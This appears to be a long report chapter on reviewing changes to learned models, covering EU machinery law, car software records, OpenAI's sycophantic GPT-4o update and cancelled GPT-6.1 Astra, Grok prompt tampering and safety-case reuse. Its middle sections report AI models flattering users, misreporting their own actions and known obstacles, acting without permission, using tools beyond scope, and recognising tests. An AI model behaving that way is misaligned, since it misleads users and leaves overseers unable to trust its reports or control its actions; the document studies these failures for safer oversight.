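The EU's newer machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, covers factory equipment such as robots, presses and production lines. Under this law, software can count as a safety component. It applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction delayed the original date by six days.

The strictest rules apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An example might be a camera system that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person nearby. The manufacturer must involve an outside body in assessing such a component. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later as the component's behaviour evolves in the ways the manufacturer intends. The law does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how far the term covers a network that the manufacturer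 trains in its own laboratory, freezes, and replaces with a new version a year later.

A plant that uses a learned model only to improve quality would usually fall outside this category. Liveline's controllers, for example, choose setpoints for plastic and rubber lines. If separate equipment performs the safety functions, the special procedure for learned safety components would not apply to the controllers. That exemption seems defensible only if the separate equipment protects against every setpoint the controllers can choose.

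The Regulation also places the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment, on anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine after sale. The modification can be physical or digital, but it counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

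Retraining fits this definition badly. If the manufacturer planned it from the start, it is not a substantial modification. The pre-approved plans for medical devices work in much the same way, though the machinery law requires less detail than FDA's modification protocol. If the plant's owner retrains the model without the manufacturer having planned it, the result may be more dangerous and still not count, because the remedy might be to restore the old parameters rather than add a guard. The definition also works only if the owner has already done some kind of hazard review, because nobody can tell whether a new version creates a hazard without looking for one.

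A machine's control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. It must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year. Both records are meant to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law. Separately, the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

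These records would be very useful to an investigator after an accident. A log might show that a new version was installed on Tuesday, and the decision data might show that it failed to recognise a worker in a reflective jacket two days later. However, neither would show whether anyone had asked about reflective jackets before the update.

### What a version record is good for

A record of versions lets people connect an incident to the software that was running. Suppose cars drive 20 million kilometres with one version and have four incidents, then drive 4 million with the next and have four more. Without version records, an analyst sees only eight incidents in 24 million kilometres, or one per 3 million. With them, the analyst can see that the rate rose from one per 5 million to one per million, which is good reason to investigate the new version and perhaps withdraw it.

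Other authorities may not be able to make that comparison. Nine EU countries besides the Netherlands had accepted the Dutch approval of Tesla's system by November, but Japan has asked whether any authority other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the carmaker's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Germany has reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were harder because one authority certified a company's update procedures and another approved its vehicles. It wants one authority to do both. Britain has objected that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities.

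Rolling back a model requires more than a record of the update. A checksum can confirm that a file is the old model, but nobody can rebuild the model from it. The information that UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to store does not include the model itself or its training data. The Regulation does require that a car can return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, when an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, but this does not cover a network that installs correctly and then misjudges cyclists. Tesla was able to go back in 2021 because it had kept a working earlier version, and a careful owner of any learned controller would do the same.

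Even a full record with a tested rollback is used only after something has gone wrong. The Williams plant's signed forms and database entries helped investigators reconstruct the accident but did not prevent it. UN Regulation No. 156 is better than a bare log because it requires the carmaker to write down what an update may affect. But most of its questions are about whether the vehicle still matches its approval. A retrained network could match in every listed respect and still behave worse at a junction missing from the approval tests.

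With little extra work, the same form could also name the people who looked for new hazards, list the situations they considered, and include the test cases that the old version passed and the new one failed. A carmaker could still fill this in carelessly, as Williams did with its checklist, but an auditor would have something specific to challenge. At present, the carmaker only has to confirm that the update "successfully passed verification and validation procedures", which it could truthfully do for a model that has a better average score but fails in situations the old one handled.

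## ChatGPT updates that were withdrawn or cancelled

A hosted language model runs on its supplier's computers, and people use it over the internet. When the supplier replaces the model, users get the new version without installing anything, and usually only the supplier has reviewed it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has publicly explained two such reviews. In April 2025 it reviewed an update, released it and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it cancelled a new version before release.

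### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

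OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further. Staff first train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Teams test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one new model and evaluate it.

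The April update combined adjustments for user feedback, newer data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations). One adjustment added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each adjustment had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job with no savings, and the original reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Two adjustments each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The frank answer's lead is then

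- with either adjustment alone: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1
- with both: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Testing each adjustment separately would reveal no problem, but a model trained with both adjustments would learn to flatter users. FDA staff want manufacturers to assess the combined effect of planned changes for much the same reason. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so it had a chance to catch the problem.

### Four checks and no test for flattery

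The model went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
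| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery, so the new version passed despite violating the specification. Staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had turned that work into a release test.

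The A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a trial too. For example, a user whom the model had encouraged to make a rash decision might well have given it a thumbs-up. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for them. Liveline's pipeline has a similar problem if it tests a controller in the simulator that trained it. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

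The hands-on testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against good numbers and released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the decision the biggest mistake in the episode.

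OpenAI's choice had some merit at the time, because testers probably have vague doubts about many new versions, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But a hazard review helps people turn a vague doubt into a specific question. Somebody could have asked what the model would tell someone who wanted to stop taking prescribed medicine, and staff could have tried a few dozen such conversations in an afternoon.

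In its account, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision or say whether a tester with doubts could have delayed the release. The worried area engineer at Flixborough did not have final authority over the decision either.

### Rollback and promises

Staff watched the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they were sure that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

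The rollback was much easier than recovering from the CrowdStrike update because OpenAI did not need to reach anyone else's computer. It did require the company to have kept the old version in working order, and it could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed. The Sunday-night change to the prompt was also a modification, made in a hurry. Management of change procedures allow hurried changes, but a fuller review should follow soon afterwards, and OpenAI does not mention one.

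OpenAI did not announce the original update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes contained few details. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had become oddly enthusiastic had no easy way to find out why.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. The company would add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It would also announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is close to AIChE's view that small changes need the same basic review as large ones.

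Willison compared the account to a good report on a computer outage, and it explains the failure more frankly than companies usually do. The promises cover what the review should look for and how much weight each kind of evidence gets. They do not include a reviewer independent of the people who want to release the model, or a named person who signs off on the release.

### A new version cancelled before release

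In early 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and the results seldom blocked a release directly. By September 2026 a poor result on a deception test could stop the release of a major model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. People use models of this kind as agents that operate computers and carry out long tasks for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the scope its users had authorised. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it also drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

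The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News also covered the decision in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

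*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's description of a model that was not always honest about its own actions, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

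The same version had improved on what the company calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing to work when a task gets hard. The improvement and the regression may therefore have had the same cause. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks can also reward it for getting past a deliberate obstacle, such as a request for permission.

OpenAI evidently looked at the two regressions separately, rather than relying on an average score that could have hidden them, and decided that they outweighed the improvements, as it had promised to do in 2025. A cancellation is better evidence of a working review than a written policy is, because a company that expects to earn money from a new model next month has strong reasons to accept its faults.

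However, the public record is thin. Jain gave the reasons in an interview and a statement to the media. Pearl's report does not identify who made the decision, whether a person or a committee, and gives no scores for the two regressions. Outsiders know what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how badly or what result OpenAI would have accepted.

OpenAI published a safety report on the version that followed, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant at first to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, so OpenAI adjusted the refusals.

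About seven weeks after cancelling one version, partly for dishonest reports, OpenAI released another that had become worse at a form of honest reporting. The second regression may have been much smaller or less dangerous, but without comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

### Comparing with the right version

OpenAI compared both new versions with GPT-6 Astra. This helps to prevent bio-creep. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and then compared GPT-6.2 Astra only with that, GPT-6.2 Astra could have looked like an improvement even if it was still less honest than GPT-6 Astra.

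Comparing a model with an older version also requires giving both the same test, and tests change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) originally listed two tests for deceiving users, called Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool. By 7 October, the list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included one called Blocker Deception, which probably checks whether a model admits that something has stopped it from finishing. According to the card's change log, when OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September, it also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). A plant that changed its release gate would likewise need to test its old controller against the new gate.

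Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that equal scores may conceal a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does in use. Process safety engineers have no experience of this problem, because a pipe at 9 kg/cm² responds the same way whether an inspector or the process applies the pressure. It is unclear how much the effect changes these scores, but the effect is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release.

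OpenAI's staff use new models for real work before the public release, and the models have access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block the internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. This evaluation resembles a pre-startup safety review more closely than a check just before public release does, because it takes place before the model operates anything.

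### A change outside the procedure

OpenAI reviewed its April update but missed the hazard. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, without going through the company's review at all. Grok, which replies to people's posts on the social network X, then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to posts on unrelated subjects.

In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add controls to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

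A prompt consists of ordinary sentences, so any colleague who read the new instruction would have understood it at once. Management of change therefore suits prompts much better than it suits model parameters. xAI had no technical barrier to enforce its procedure, which depended on people choosing to follow it. The Irving refinery had the same weakness, because its software let staff move a request forward without the right reviewers.

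Controlling the prompt was still not enough to prevent a failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI said that an update to other code had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. A review limited to proposed prompt edits would have missed this change, so reviewers needed to check the complete set of instructions that reached the model.

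### Moving names and pinned versions

Many businesses build products on hosted models, which their software requests by name. Suppliers commonly offer two kinds of name. A moving name, such as "gpt-4o", refers to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. A pinned name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", includes a date and refers to the same version until the supplier retires it.

Customers who use a model name that always points to the latest version receive updates automatically. Pinning a specific version lets a customer carry out a management-of-change review, because staff can run the old and new versions on the same cases, study the negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) and choose when to switch. People who use ChatGPT itself have much less control. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu and did not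 restore it for paying users until many of them complained.

Providers eventually retire pinned versions. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the version behind its "latest" names. OpenAI gave developers three months to stop using a preview of GPT-4.5.

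Whether such notice periods are long enough depends on how long the customer's tests take. Two months is plenty for a shop's chatbot, but too short for medical software that needs four months of validation. Khan and Saeed advise going back to the last validated version during a new assessment, which is impossible if the supplier has switched that version off. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That could help an investigator, but it does not guarantee that customers can keep using the models.

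Version numbers are a poor guide to what has changed, so customers need a model's full name and a description of the changes. A month after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published a safety card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

Even a pinned model can start to behave differently, because its answers also depend on the supplier's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine adjustment to how the company shared work between servers raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. The engineers did not intend to change the model, much as nobody at Flixborough thought of the cooling water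 as a modification.

### Measuring a hosted model from outside

Customers can test for such changes themselves. An early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the two versions, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

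Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the models mostly guessed and that the June version had mainly changed its usual guess. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The decline on this test was real, but much smaller than the first figures suggested.

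The paper's programming test led to a similar dispute. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks did not make the code any worse, as critics reasonably objected, so the test was a misleading measure of ability. But it was a useful warning about an unannounced change, because a customer whose software ran the answers automatically would have seen most of them suddenly fail.

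*Model Equality Testing*, a 2025 conference paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, describes a more general method. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. The method therefore collects several answers to each question in a set, both from a trusted copy of the model and from the hosted service. A statistical test then estimates whether two identical models would be likely to give answers that differ this much. In tests of 31 services offering Meta's freely downloadable Llama models, 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had published.

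Customers of a hosted model with secret parameters have no trusted copy, but they can save a few hundred answers on the day they approve a version, then ask the same questions every week and compare the answers. The questions should come from their own use of the model, including the rare cases that a hazard review identified. A difference would mean that the model may no longer behave like the approved version, which is enough reason to start a review and ask the supplier what changed, though it would not show whether the model had become more dangerous.

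## Proposals for review in proportion to the change

When an owner finds that a model has changed, they need to decide how much of the earlier safety work to repeat. Engineers often present that work as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. On a strict view, every retraining invalidates the whole case, because the evidence describes a model that is no longer running. Researchers have proposed ways to keep the parts that remain valid. An older approach is to design the system so that its safety hardly depends on the model.

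### Reusing parts of a safety case

At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the work of building a safety case for a learned component into six stages. In 2023 Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, proposed repeating only the stages that a change affects. For a distillation-column controller retrained on newer data, the work might divide like this:

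| Stage | After retraining on newer data |
|---|---|
| Scope: what the system needs from the component | Keep, if the plant is the same |
| Safety requirements for the model | Keep, if the hazards and limits are the same |
| Data | Check the new data only |
| Learning | Record the new training run |
| Verification | Repeat |
| Deployment | Repeat the tests on the plant's own computer |

The developers prepare for changes while they write the first safety case. They go through its assumptions and set up monitors for those whose failure would undermine the argument. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor checks for voices that don't sound adult. In another of the York examples, a classifier with 87% accuracy is acceptable because the object in question appears only once every ten hours, which implies a mistake about every 77 hours. If the object starts to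 appear every hour, the same model will make a mistake about every 8 hours.

When a monitor goes off, or a developer wants to improve the model, Picardi and colleagues expect people rather than software to assess the effect on the safety case and write down their reasoning. The team may decide to leave the model unchanged and restrict where the system operates. If the model needs retraining, it chooses a method that keeps as much of the old evidence valid as possible. One option is transfer learning, in which developers freeze most layers of a network and retrain the rest.

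However, any of a model's answers can change even if most of its parameters are frozen, because developers usually retrain the last layers, which determine the output. The team could still test the finished model and reuse only evidence that retraining cannot affect, such as checks on the labels of old data. This seems right, but the team would have to repeat the most expensive work if the tests need a physical machine. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. Engineers have used the six-stage method in full, for example on a network that detects wildfires, but transfer assurance was still a concept when the York team described it.

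Reuse is harder for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the York method to them, with a delivery vehicle as the example. It points out that the reward influences which situations the controller explores, and therefore the data it learns from. A team that adjusted the reward would have to reopen the data stage as well as the learning stage.

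### Searching the argument for what a change breaks

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), from Siemens and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, propose automating part of the search for invalid evidence. They draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. They turn each end point into a measurement or logical formula that a computer can check, tag it, and store it in a database.

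Their example is an emergency brake on a driverless factory vehicle, which uses a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles. The network sometimes detects an object that isn't there. The safety case treats such a false alarm as a nuisance and not a hazard, but this is true only if nothing runs into the back of the vehicle when it stops. The team therefore wrote the assumption as a formula, which in simplified form is

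gap behind ≥ braking distance of the follower → no collision during the stop.

The tags on its parts include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive".

Suppose the followers travel at 1.5 m/s and slow down by 1 m/s every second. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. That is about 1.1 metres here, so a gap of 1.5 metres is enough. The company then installs the same system in a factory where the followers travel at 2 m/s and need 2 metres to stop. A query for "braking distance" finds the assumption that the gap is long enough, and the software can recalculate the distance and mark the assumption as invalid. The camera and network are the same in both factories, but a false alarm in the second could cause a crash.

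The next step depends on how much of the argument still holds. If all the evidence still holds, staff update the stored values and close the task. This would happen if the camera took pictures more often, because the vehicle would then travel less far before braking. If some evidence fails, staff may be able to restore it by collecting data or improving the model. If the change brings new kinds of mistake, staff have to rewrite the argument itself, for example when developers replace a network that detects whole objects with one that labels every pixel.

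A query can find only what somebody has written down and tagged. If a brake stopped for no reason ten times a shift, staff might switch it off, but the formula would still be true. Nobody at Flixborough would have tagged the cooling water as a cause of cracks in steel. Cheng and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest repeating some of the original tests even when all the evidence appears valid. Their method also saves less work after retraining than after a change of factory, because new parameters put every test result for the network in doubt. They built a research prototype and do not report using it in a working factory.

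*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a simpler rule. The owner records which versions of which components each check used, and marks the check as stale when any of those components changes. This would catch a replaced robot gripper, which can make learned behaviour unsafe even if the software stays the same. The rule needs no formulas, so a small plant could apply it with a spreadsheet. However, nobody has tested it over several generations of a system that keeps revising itself.

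### Grading the change

Other proposals sort changes by how much review they need. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, recommends analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change. Minor changes might need only targeted tests. A change to the machine's body, its core behaviour, the hazards it faces or what it has authority to do may require re-evaluating the whole system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that software renew the evidence for low-impact claims and that people review the high-stakes ones.

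Whoever wants to release an update may call it minor to avoid a fuller review. Some schemes make this easy. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes updates partly by their purpose. Retraining a model for its original task needs no review of its intended use, but adapting it to a new task does. That rule is sensible for intended use, but a company could easily stretch it into a general exemption, and retraining for an unchanged purpose can still introduce negative flips. At the Williams plant, reviewers indicated on a checklist that the new valves did not need a fuller hazard analysis.

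A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project choose the grade. It can also base the grade on a measurement. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that when two versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. The change in accuracy therefore cannot be larger than the disagreement rate ρ, the share of cases on which they differ:

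|change in accuracy| ≤ ρ.

An owner can measure ρ, the share of cases on which the old and new versions differ, by running both on live data, without knowing the right answers. If the versions differ on 0.4% of cases and the owner can tolerate a drop of one percentage point in accuracy, the new version passes. If they differ on 8%, people check a sample of the disagreements. In tests of 785 pairs of old and new models on replayed data, 56% of harmless updates passed without anyone checking an answer. For the rest, people had to check a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 if they had checked cases at random.

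This makes it harder to disguise a large change as a small one, but it does not show whether the few changed answers are dangerous. If the worst mistake is B times as harmful as an ordinary one, the limit on the change in average harm becomes Bρ. With B at 1,000, the two versions could differ on at most one case in 100,000 for the same one-point guarantee to hold, and choosing B would require a hazard review. The simple version of the method is also a poor fit for setpoints, because two controllers will rarely choose exactly the same temperature. Balachandran offers an extension for some measures that vary smoothly.

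The method also has an error budget that limits the chance of a false verdict over any number of updates. Real declines small enough to fall within the tolerance can still add up, as in bio-creep, unless the owner also compares each version with the original.

Some forms of graded review are already in use. Medical-device makers release planned updates under predetermined change control plans. Waymo tests candidate software for its driverless cars before starting service under new operating conditions. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company runs the software through a set of simulated scenarios and compares the resulting collisions and serious injuries with fixed criteria. It also compares the simulator's results with test-track runs of the same software.

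*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that change control plans and the EU AI Act's provision for planned changes both describe versions that don't exist yet. It suggests that the test for accepting a retrained model could include an upper limit on the model's probability of failure. But showing that this probability is low takes a great many runs.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and that one run does not affect the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is

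(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, an owner needs a clean record so long that a system with p = 0.001 would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

For small p, the number of clean runs needed is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 0.001, one failed run raises the total needed to about 4,700. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

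The runs also have to resemble real use, including its rare conditions. Runs in a plant are unlikely to be fully independent, because neighbouring runs share the same weather and feedstock. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses how to assess software without assuming independence.

If a run on the distillation column lasts four hours, 3,000 runs take more than 16 months. A plant that retrains monthly would replace the model 16 times in that period. Each version would complete only about 180 runs, and if none of them failed, the plant could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 60. A simulator could complete 3,000 runs much faster, but they would be evidence about the column only to the extent that the simulator behaves like it.

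The plant would therefore like to count runs by earlier versions as evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, but they agree that it is hard to calculate how much to discount the old evidence.

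A belief that the new version is better does not go far by itself. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor who knows the old system's failure probability, pₐ, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The highest average failure probability consistent with those beliefs is

c × pₐ + (1 − c) × 1.

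With pₐ at 1 in 1,000 and c at 95%, this is about 5%, or 1 in 20. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 5% of doubt, in which case the new system could fail every time.

A few successful runs of the new version make that extreme case implausible. The formulas in Salako and colleagues give the number of runs then needed for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The figures below scale one of their driverless-car examples to that target. The assessor starts out 90% confident that each version fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.

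| Clean runs by the old version | Clean runs needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| Old version ignored | about 750 |
| 3,000 | about 190 |
| 100,000 | about 1,120 |

The first row is well below 3,000 because the assessor already has a favourable opinion of the new version. The last row is more surprising because a longer clean record for the old version makes the task harder. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 without a failure, so such a record suggests that the old version failed even less often. But neither the record nor the assessor's stated beliefs rule out a much worse successor.

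The second row looks promising for the column, because 190 runs take only 32 days. But it requires 95% confidence that the new version is no worse, and that confidence needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues suggest using the history of similar changes. A company that has retrained hundreds of models could count how often the new one was less reliable. If retraining changed only the random seed, the new version would be as likely to be worse as better, so the confidence would be about 50% and the old version's record would not reduce the number of new runs. Retraining after a change of feedstock adds another problem, because the old runs took place under different conditions.

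### Fixed limits and independent shutdown

Safety evidence stays valid longer for parts of the system that retraining does not change. Plant operators can put a learned controller behind a limiter that blocks setpoints outside a fixed range, and install a separate system that shuts the process down in an emergency. Hawkins and colleagues note that backup from parts that do not learn can reduce what has to be proved about the model in a safety case.

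*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the target for a real shutdown system, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs it to act. A plant with the same target could run 3,000 realistic trials of its shutdown system and keep relying on the results while it retrained the controller every month.

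This approach has the most practical experience behind it. Independent shutdown systems are standard in nuclear and chemical plants, and Liveline uses a permitted range and a fallback controller on working production lines. The approach still has two gaps.

A limiter that checks one setpoint at a time can miss a harmful sequence. If the allowed range is 120 to 135°C, the controller could switch between the two ends every five minutes, and the column's pressure might swing dangerously. Whether a setpoint is safe also depends on the state of the plant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that nobody can judge an action from the command alone, because the same command has different effects in different states. A setpoint of 135°C may be safe when the cooling water is cold but not on a hot afternoon.

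Engineers can respond by limiting how fast the setpoint changes and lowering the ceiling as the cooling water warms. Each new rule closes a gap, but it also makes the limiter more complicated and needs its own hazard review. Even then, a review team may not think of every harmful sequence.

The other gap is that a new controller can change how often the plant needs the shutdown system, and in what circumstances. If dᵢ is the number of demands of type i each year and qᵢ is the chance that the shutdown system fails on such a demand, the expected number of failures a year is

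Σ dᵢ × qᵢ.

Suppose the shutdown system fails on 1 in 10,000 slow rises in pressure but on 1 in 100 fast ones.

| Controller | Demands a year | Share that are fast | Average time between shutdown failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 5% | 1,700 years |
| More demands | 10 | 5% | 170 years |
| More fast demands | 1 | 50% | 200 years |
| Both | 10 | 50% | 20 years |

The shutdown system is the same in every row. With the old mix of demands, it fails about once in 1,700 demands, which meets the target of 1 in 1,000. When half the demands are fast, it fails about once in 200, so the 3,000 trials no longer support the claim unless they included enough fast rises.

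A plant could set a maximum number of demands in its hazard analysis and restore the old controller if the new one exceeds it. But even ten demands a year is less than one a month, so a model replaced monthly may be gone before anyone notices the increase. The limiter probably acts more often than the shutdown system and would give an earlier warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats frequent activation of such a filter as a sign that safety margins are shrinking. Engineers could also compare the demands before release by running both versions through the same simulated disturbances.

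Adding another independent shutdown channel can also help. The plant would then be unprotected only when both channels fail, so for the same demands the pair should be at least as safe as one channel, except in rare cases where the addition itself causes a problem. However, *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* cautions that a second channel of a different design does not make the reliability of the whole system easier to assess.

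Developers can also limit the model's parameters instead of its outputs. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region around the current parameters in which every possible model meets a chosen requirement, such as 90% accuracy on its existing task. After retraining, software moves any parameters that fall outside the region back into it. If the region for the steam valve allowed w₁ to lie between 1.8 and 2.4, a retrained value of 2.6 would become 2.4. The guarantee holds for any new data or training method, apart from a small probability of error because the researchers estimate accuracy from a sample.

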